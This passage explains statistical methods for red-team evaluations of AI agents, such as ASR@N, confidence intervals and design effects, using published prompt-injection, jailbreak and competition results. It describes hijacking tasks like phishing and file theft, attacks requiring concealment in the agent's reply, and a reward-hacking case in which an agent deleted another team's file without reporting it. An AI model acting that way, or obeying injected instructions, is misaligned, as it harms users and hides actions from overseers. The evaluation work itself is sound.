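*Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same outcome and 0 if they split evenly. If one of five runs differs from the rest, the task's score drops from 1 to 0.36. If each task's true success rate p replaces q, outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the average chance that two runs of the same task disagree, which is 2p(1 − p) for each task.

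A small number of runs inflates the score. A task on which the agent succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five results can't split evenly.

If safe attempts count as successes, model A's true outcome consistency is 0.81 and model B's is 0.90. Model B's score would rise to 1, the maximum, if it failed every time on its weak request. An agent that failed every time on every request would also score 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measure to be separate from the success rate, and they warn that a consistent agent can still pursue goals its user doesn't want. In a milder example from Larsen's results, Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models but had the lowest refusal rate, 78.5% of responses, compared with 92.5% for Qwen 3 8B.

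*Path consistency*, which the paper calls trajectory consistency, has two parts. One compares how often each type of action appears in different runs. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Order can matter a lot for safety. For example, an agent that deletes a database and then tries to back it up takes the same types of action as one that backs it up first, but it loses the data.

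*Resource consistency* measures how much a task's resource use, such as its running time or number of tool calls, varies between runs. For each resource, the paper divides the standard deviation by the mean. It then averages these ratios and raises e to the power of minus that average. If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Outcome consistency was low to modest for every model, and newer models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Their use of computing resources varied widely,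 especially on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable on harder tasks.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The experiments used temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, so agents running at higher temperatures may be less consistent than those tested.

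Most of these results concern whether agents completed legitimate tasks, so they don't show how consistently the same models refuse harmful requests. A red team can still use the formulas with safe and unsafe labels in place of success and failure. A change in the steps an agent takes could also be an early warning. If an agent asks for permission before a risky action on four runs out of five, the run where it didn't ask may be worth investigating even if nothing went wrong.

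### How many attempts should N be?

With untrimmed sampling, a model gives every token some probability, so it gives every harmful answer some probability. For any input with p above zero, 1 − (1 − p)^N approaches 100% as N grows. A critic could therefore object that a high ASR@N shows only that the tester made many attempts.

Some published comparisons give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method, which had 392 responses per goal to choose from, and 31% for a rival method, which had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

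A very large N also makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model fails on 1% of attempts at every input and another on 10%. With 25 attempts, their ASRs are 22% and 93%. With 1,000 attempts, both are above 99.9%, although the second model still fails ten times as often per attempt. As Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a test is informative only if safe and unsafe models would get different results. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand it. If the attack works equally often on both, withstanding it is no evidence of safety.

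ASR@N is still useful despite this objection, because attackers don't have unlimited attempts. If p is one in a billion, an attacker needs about 693 million attempts for an even chance of success, which would take 22 years at one attempt per second. Models also approach 100% at very different speeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that for any single input, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over many inputs can fall much more slowly if some inputs have very low success rates.

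It is sensible to base N, the number of attempts, on a stated threat. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers specify what counts as a success, which goals the attacker might have, and what resources and constraints the attacker faces. Suppose a service blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, and the red team is worried about an attacker with five accounts. Then N is 100, and a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service used the same model but blocked accounts after four suspicious requests, N would fall to 20 and the chance to 18%.

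When it is unclear how many attempts an attacker can make, a tester can report ASR@N for several values of N, such as 1, 10 and 100, using the same stored attempts. A tester can also estimate the attack's cost in dollars. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for finding a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the harmful requests in some area. The estimate is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks tried, times the attempts needed to check each one. Readers can compare it with the budget of the attacker they have in mind, although it will go out of date as prices change.

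Counting successes within N attempts doesn't measure how much harm those successes could do, however well N is chosen. Zhang and colleagues graded the harmful responses from their strongest attack as a gesture towards the harmful task, a general description of it, or specific details that someone could use. Within 100 attempts against the same defence, the attack drew at least one harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B for 67 of 100 goals, but usable details for only 24. The counts were 22 and 8 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 15 and 1 for Gemma 2 9B.

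## What happens when attacks on leading models are retried?

Most published figures on retried attacks concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. If the agent follows them, it may send private data to the attacker or run a harmful program.

Retrying such an attack can take little effort. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, explains that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed attackers to extract data without any action by the user. When the victim doesn't have to click on anything, the attacker loses little from a failed attempt and can try again immediately.

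### From 57% to 80% in 25 attempts

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early official retry experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside AgentDojo, a public test framework that simulates office, travel, Slack and banking tools. Each agent had a legitimate task and encountered an injected task while doing it.

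The experiment used five injected tasks: emailing a stranger something harmless, running a malicious script, giving away a login code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting the user's five largest files before demanding a ransom. With one attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

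If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. About a fifth never did, so the chance of success must have varied a great deal from one attack to another. CAISI did find large differences between the five tasks. Attacks using a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks, succeeded often, while attempts to steal files succeeded much less often.

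Improving the attack raised the success rate more than repeating it did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Retrying the old attack would reach 81% in 15 attempts if every task carried the same 11% risk, but the retry experiment suggests that some tasks would take many more attempts.

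CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models for the same weakness and found them easier to hijack than leading US models. In some cases, the hijacked DeepSeek models sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. CAISI then helped analyse a public attack competition, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

### Anthropic's results by number of attempts

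Anthropic's system cards for its 2026 models give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports the figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's figures. These figures come from ART, a benchmark that grew out of a competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan.

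The last column below shows what the larger number of attempts would produce if every target had the same per-attempt risk.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If all targets had equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injected tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 | 0% |
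| Claude Mythos Preview, ART | 0.6% | 4.8% after 100 | 45% |

In computer use, where the agent works through a graphical interface, a test with one attempt would have badly understated the risk from a persistent attacker. The attacker succeeded in 17.8% of scenarios with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The attacker therefore succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others. Mythos Preview's failures were also concentrated in some scenarios, since a hundred attempts multiplied the attacker's success rate by 8, while a uniform chance of success would have multiplied it by 75.

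Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure for computer use from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test set may have been very small, and the safeguards may have changed the outcome in only three scenarios. The 17.8% can't be a share of 14 scenarios, so it is presumably an average over many attempts.

The notes also give single-attempt rates for computer use with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length. Mythos Preview's rate was 0.43%, about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's. The improvement against a persistent attacker could be much smaller. A 0.43% average could mean that anywhere from 0.43% to 58% of scenarios fail within 200 attempts, depending on how the failures are spread across scenarios. In a separate test of browser agents without safeguards, one attack out of 148 succeeded against Mythos Preview.

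Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports two figures for coding agents from the June card for Claude Fable 5. With 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, up to 56% of scenarios could have failed at least once within the 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios that failed at least once, almost none did.

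The coding results are also hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in February, and the newer Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in June. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacks had become stronger, and the two rates aren't enough to tell which.

Anthropic's later cards avoid this problem by comparing models tested together. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic lists prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use among the areas with the largest gains. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reports, although Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The cards' summaries describe these changes in words and don't give success rates by number of attempts. The tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent also left out the extra safeguards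 that Anthropic uses in its products, so the results apply more to the model itself than to those products.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol give robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection, where the attack is in the message to the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the attack arrives in outside material. Cross considers the indirect injection score the important one for agents, because they constantly read text that strangers have written.

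A score of 97.13% means 2.87% of cases failed. If that is a per-attempt rate, anywhere from 2.87% to 95% of the attacks could succeed at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI's jailbreak test does allow repeated attempts, but its pass rate isn't directly comparable to a per-attempt score.

A high score may also reflect the limits of the test more than the robustness of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress. The company therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that searches for attacks automatically. Even many retries of attacks that a model has already learned to resist would add little information.

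Tests by other organisations show a marked change in Google's models. In Anthropic's comparison of 14 models on ART, attacks on the most vulnerable Gemini model had a success rate of 75.6% after 100 attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect injection in Gray Swan's tests.

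Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, also reports how often jailbreaks obtain help with chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt on Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the models' protections weakened under sustained pressure, so these figures understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

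### Why these figures don't make a ranking

The published results don't show that Fable 5 is seven times safer than GPT-6 Sol, because the two companies used different attacks on different tasks. Sol's 97.13% corresponds to a failure rate of 2.87%, compared with 0.41% for Fable 5, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. In CAISI's experiment, changing the attack raised one model's failure rate by 70 points, from 11% to 81%.

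Results also depend on the settings. In computer use, single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking and 20.0% without it. Across 200 attempts, safeguards changed the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. A fair comparison would give every model the same attacks, number of attempts and rule for success, with every company's safeguards either on or off. It would also have to include attacks designed for each model, because an attacker targeting one product will study it.

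### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Public competitions come closer to this, because the same people attack many models under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the US and UK governments' testing institutes. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer. Four of the scenarios came from a trial round, which the main results leave out.

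In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one, an assistant was checking its user's email, and the participant tried to make it mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent take the harmful action without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

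Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate was 4.8% for tool-use agents, 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents.

Requiring concealment lowers all these rates, some more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those. For Opus 4.5 that share was 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini failed 17 times as often as Opus with concealment required, but only about eight times as often counting harmful actions alone. The eightfold gap is the relevant one for a company that would suffer the damage whether or not the agent admitted it.

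Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters. Most of the models also ran without a reasoning step. Real attackers usually know less and face more defences, although they can also use several turns.

### A pooled rate is not a repeat rate

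Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario before calculating the competition's attack success rates, so the data contain no exact repeats. The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore not the chance that an attack will work if someone sends it again.

A success rate pooled across attempts mixes the quality of people's ideas with the randomness of the model. Suppose one participant tries 99 useless wordings and then finds one that works every time, while another sends a single wording 100 times and it works once. Both have a success rate of 1%, but if each resends the wording that worked, the first will succeed and the second will almost certainly fail.

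In a follow-up test, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including against the model each had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these same-model reruns succeeded. An attacker with a working attack on Opus 4.5 therefore has something like an even chance of success with each use, a hundred times the pooled rate. The rerun rate is below 100% partly because some attacks had worked by luck the first time. The competition judged each attack only once, so participants must also have discarded some that would have worked on a second try.

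The pooled rate also depends on how participants spent their time, since they could switch between models and scenarios. A few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. Participants could reuse a successful attack with small changes, and one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as they would if every attempt had the same chance of working. But the same pattern could appear if attacks improved while targets got harder.

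Opus 4.5's failures were concentrated, like those in Anthropic's own tests. It received about 12,000 attempts. Spread evenly over 37 scenarios at a uniform 0.5%, they would have produced at least one success in about 80% of scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%. (The comparison is rough because the attempts weren't spread evenly.)

The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. In its November 2026 challenge, Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 2.8% and 3.2% rates are not directly comparable, because the models,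 tasks and unit of counting all differed between the two challenges.

The competition is better evidence of how the models rank than of how often they fail. The ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the Claude models were also the most resistant when every model faced the same stored attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest target during the competition, but the stored attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B.

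### Cheating without an attacker

Agents can also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes the test that scores a task without properly doing the task, or crosses a boundary to finish it. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

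The test has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The average is a sensible main figure here because each run resembles ordinary work.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but neither the article nor the tracker's front page gives the total number of runs per model. At least some of the 25 scenarios must have more than one variant. With one variant each, there would be 125 runs per model, which fits Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% (one run in 125) but not GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%.

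The published confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width that 140 independent runs would give. This is narrow enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but small differences near the top of the table could be due to chance. The average also doesn't show how the cheating was distributed across scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%. If the risk were instead 4.1% in every scenario, about a fifth of them would show some cheating within five runs. A developer could fix the first model by finding the one bad scenario, but the second would need a more general change.

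## How many inputs and how many repeats does a test need?

A tester who can run a fixed number of attempts can use them to test more inputs or to repeat each input more times. More inputs usually give a better estimate of a model's average failure rate. Repeats are more useful when the tester cares about particular inputs, or about an attacker who keeps trying. In both cases, precision depends on the effective number of independent attempts, which can be far smaller than the number recorded.

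### Intervals for a single input

Suppose a tester sends one input N times in fresh sessions, and each attempt fails with the same probability p. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly c failures is

C(N, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(N − c).

The obvious estimate of p is the observed share of failures, f = c/N. A *95% confidence interval* adds a range around it, using a method that should capture the true p in about 95% of tests. The most common version, the normal interval, is

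f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/N).

The 95% confidence interval based on the normal approximation works badly when failures are rare. With one failure in 50 attempts, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures in 50 attempts, it runs from 0% to 0%, although 50 safe responses don't prove that the model never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval as one replacement. With z = 1.96, its limits are

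[f + z²/(2N) ± z × √(f(1 − f)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

This gives a range of 0% to 7.1% for no failures in 50 attempts, and 0.4% to 10.5% for one failure. The Clopper-Pearson interval takes its limits directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the value of p at which c or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the value at which c or more failures would have that chance. For one failure in 50 attempts, it runs from 0.05% to 10.6%.

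Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated tests whose true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 attempts, the normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. It does much worse when failures are rare. If p is 1% and N is 100, it contains the true rate in only 63% of tests, mainly because 37% of tests have no failures and therefore an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contains the true rate in 92% of tests and Clopper-Pearson in 98%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than it needs to be. For a safety claim, though, an upper limit that is too low is a worse mistake than one that is too high, so some extra width may be worth having.

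### The rule of three

When every attempt is safe, the tester mainly needs an upper limit on p. By the 5% standard used so far, that limit is the failure rate at which N safe attempts in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/N. This is the *rule of three*. (It gives a slightly lower limit than the upper ends of the intervals above, because those allow only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

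| Failure rate to exclude | Safe attempts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers apply only if no attempt fails. A model that fails on 0.5% of attempts is below the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 473 attempts.

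This rule makes published results of zero failures easier to interpret. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an anti-scheming study in which one OpenAI model never misgraded in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, that excludes rates above about 0.11%. In their own example, they trained a small Qwen model further to write a safer kind of password check. The original and retrained models typically both produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, so a tester could say only that both rates were probably below 0.15%, not whether the retraining had helped. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm by direct counting that it had.

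Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more attempts than putting an upper limit on it. To get a standard error of one-tenth of the rate, a tester needs about 9,900 attempts if the rate is 1%, and about a million if it is 0.01%.

### Six thousand failed attacks

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which anyone could email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secrets. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, on the success rate per email.

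That limit assumes the attempts were independent, but they were not. For example, one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each sender's emails would all succeed or all fail together, the challenge contained only about 2,000 independent attempts, and the limit rises to 0.15%.

Earlier emails also affected how Fiu handled later ones. At first Fiu processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. According to Irarrázaval's earlier post, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Fiu also began skipping emails and needed several restarts. Later senders therefore faced a warier target than the first ones did.

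Even if the emails were independent, the 0.05% limit would apply only to the average email of the kind people sent. Suppose one email in 10,000 used a method that works half the time. The average success rate would be 0.005%, and 6,000 emails would have a 74% chance of producing no successes. Anyone who knew the method would still get the secrets about half the time. Irarrázaval had also told Fiu not to reply, to save money, so most senders learned nothing from a failed attempt. Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate ones.

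The limit also doesn't carry over to other settings. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attacks on the same model succeeded in a computer-use setting. Dziemian and colleagues found a 0.5% success rate for the older Opus 4.5, which would produce about 30 successes in 6,000 attempts. Willison (2026) is right that the failed emails don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

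### Why 2,000 attempts may be worth only 161

Most tests use many inputs, and repeats of one input tend to have more similar outcomes than attempts at different inputs. If a tester draws n inputs at random from a wider population and makes m attempts at each, the variance of the average failure rate is

(between-input variance)/n + (within-input variance)/(n × m).

The between-input variance measures how much p differs from one input to another. The within-input variance is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness that remains when the input stays the same. Extra repeats reduce only the within-input term, but extra inputs reduce both terms. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the within-input term is constant for a fixed total of n × m attempts. The most precise plan is therefore to use as many inputs as possible, with one attempt each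 if there are enough.

The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between inputs. Model A, which fails on 5% of attempts at every request, has an r of 0, so a repeat is as informative as a new request. Model B, which fails half the time on one request in ten and never on the others, has an r of 0.47. Rewriting the variance formula in terms of r shows that repeating inputs multiplies the variance, compared with the same number of independent attempts, by

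1 + (m − 1) × r.

Statisticians call this the *design effect*, and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. The table applies it to 2,000 attempts with a failure rate of 5% and an r of 0.6.

| Inputs × repeats | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.0 points |
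| 1,000 × 2 | 1.6 | 1,250 | ±1.2 points |
| 100 × 20 | 12.4 | 161 | ±3.4 points |

If results from repeats of the same input have a correlation of 0.6, two repeats of each of 100 inputs estimate the mean as precisely as 125 independent attempts. Unlimited repeats would raise that only to about 167 (100/0.6), so in a test with 20 repeats per input, the other 18 add little to the precision of the estimate.

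A tester who treated all 2,000 attempts as independent would report a margin of ±1.0 points for every row. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling answers this way. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simple standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, but it is correct only if r is zero. A tester can instead calculate the failure share for each input, take the standard deviation of those n shares, and divide it by √n. This standard error includes both sources of variance.

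The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing which found that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting them would make the confidence intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Different inputs can also form clusters. On a mathematics benchmark that translates the same questions into several languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. In a safety test, ten wordings of one harmful request should count as one cluster, because a model that refuses the first wording will probably refuse most of the others.

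Clustering matters even when nothing fails. If all 2,000 attempts in the 100 × 20 test are safe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the average failure rate, but only when attempts are independent. If every input in the wider population either always fails or never does, the 20 repeats add no information and the limit is 3/100, or 3%. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate r from the data, so the 3% limit is safer to report.

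Mustahsan and colleagues measured r on two sets of capability questions, mostly with 64 attempts per question, and found that it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The range for refusals could be different. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) fills question templates with many values and finds that a small subset of them causes most of the errors, which gives some reason to expect a high r when failures are rare. A short pilot with several repeats per input can give a rough estimate of r for the test at hand.

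### When repeats are worth buying

The case for one attempt per input assumes that new inputs are free, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) states in its own derivation of the result. Realistic agent scenarios can take days to build. If a new input costs k times as much as one attempt, the most precise test for a given budget uses about

√(k × (1 − r)/r)

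repeats per input. With r = 0.6 and inputs that cost 50 times as much as an attempt, that comes to about six.

Repeats also become more valuable when the tester cares about a fixed list of inputs rather than a wider population. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the between-input term shrinks as the test covers more of the list, and disappears when the test covers all of it. If the 100 inputs in the 100 × 20 test are the whole list, the standard error falls from 1.7 percentage points to 0.3, and only more repeats can reduce it further. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar limit on a general-knowledge benchmark. Its plan allocated the budget to new questions first, then to new wordings once the questions ran out, which roughly halved the error.

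The standard estimate of ASR@N requires at least N stored attempts at each input. A test with two attempts per input can estimate the mean very well, but it can't directly estimate ASR@10. To get that estimate, a tester has to make more attempts or extrapolate with a statistical model.

Estimating the failure rate for an individual input also takes repeated attempts. Two safe attempts rule out only rates above 78%, and 20 rule out rates above 14%. A tester who follows Larsen's suggested minimum of three attempts or Broadwater's range of 20 to 50 therefore learns little about whether a particular request fails 1% of the time.

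Testing more inputs also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose a red team has 20 requests about severe harms and wants to show that the model fails on each of them less than 1% of the time. It could send each request 300 times and accept the ones with no failures. If the true failure rate on all 20 requests were 1%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the red team would need to send each request about 600 times with no failures, or 12,000 attempts in total.

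Repeating every input equally often may be wasteful if some inputs are easy to classify. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses each new attempt on a prompt whose rate could still be above or below a threshold. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, its method had tried only 51% of the prompts after an average of two attempts per prompt. It kept returning to the prompts whose rates were close to the 95% threshold.

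When failures are rare and the tester wants to find any failure at all, trying many requests works better than repeating one. With a model like B, 20 attempts at one random request have a 10% chance of finding a failure, while one attempt at each of 20 random requests has a 64% chance. Repeating a request is necessary when the tester is concerned about a rare failure on that particular request, because testing other requests wouldn't reveal it. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as a possible failure rate for a well-trained model. Ruling out that rate on one request would take about three million attempts, all of them safe.

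### Sessions, accounts and days

Attempts in the same session may resemble each other for the same reasons as attempts at the same input. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at one request, ten in each of ten sessions, and half of the variance in results is between sessions. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 100 attempts give about as much information as 18 independent ones. They would give as much as 100 independent ones if each attempt had a fresh session.

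With n inputs, s separate sessions per input and m attempts per session, the variance of the mean has three parts:

(between-input variance)/n + (between-session variance)/(n × s) + (within-session variance)/(n × s × m).

This formula assumes that each session contains only one input. If every input runs through the same few accounts, adding inputs doesn't average out the differences between accounts, so the between-session variance is divided only by the number of accounts.

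The day of testing can matter in the same way. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% margin of error on its refusal rate was at most about ±5 percentage points, even assuming that repeats added no information. Weeks later, the rate had risen by 28 points. The margin applied only to the service at the time of the first test, and adding more prompts then could not have accounted for the later change.

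### Comparing two models

A tester comparing two models, or one model before and after a change, should send both the same inputs. Some inputs are difficult for every model, and subtracting the two results for each input removes much of that shared variation. If the two models' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across inputs, this *paired* analysis halves the variance of the difference.

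Suppose each model gets one attempt at the same 1,000 inputs, and the old model fails on 50 of them and the new one on 35. Treating these as unrelated samples gives a 95% interval for the improvement of −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, which includes zero. If both models failed on 30 inputs, only the old one on 20, and only the new one on 5, the paired interval is narrower, from 0.5 to 2.5 points. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such data, uses only the 25 inputs on which the models differed. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen about once in 250 tests.

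With repeated attempts, the tester first averages each model's results for each input and then takes the differences. One way to get an interval is the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the n tested, allowing the same input to appear more than once.
2. Keep every attempt by both models at each input drawn, and calculate the difference in their average failure rates.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

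The draw has to select whole inputs, because drawing single attempts would again treat repeats as independent. If the test includes several wordings of each request, the draw should select whole requests, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with its paraphrased questions.

The bootstrap has the same weakness near zero as the normal interval. If neither model fails during the test, every bootstrap sample gives a difference of zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small tests and recommended a Bayesian paired method instead.

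Many published tests are too small to detect modest differences. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that safety datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that with 50 prompts per condition and success rates near 50%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 3%, a test needs about 1,500 independent attempts per model, though comparing the models prompt by prompt can reduce this number.

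Comparing more models produces more false discoveries. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even if all were equally safe, we would still expect nine or ten false differences on average at the usual 5% significance threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, runs every pairwise comparison and then makes the threshold stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

### Stopping early

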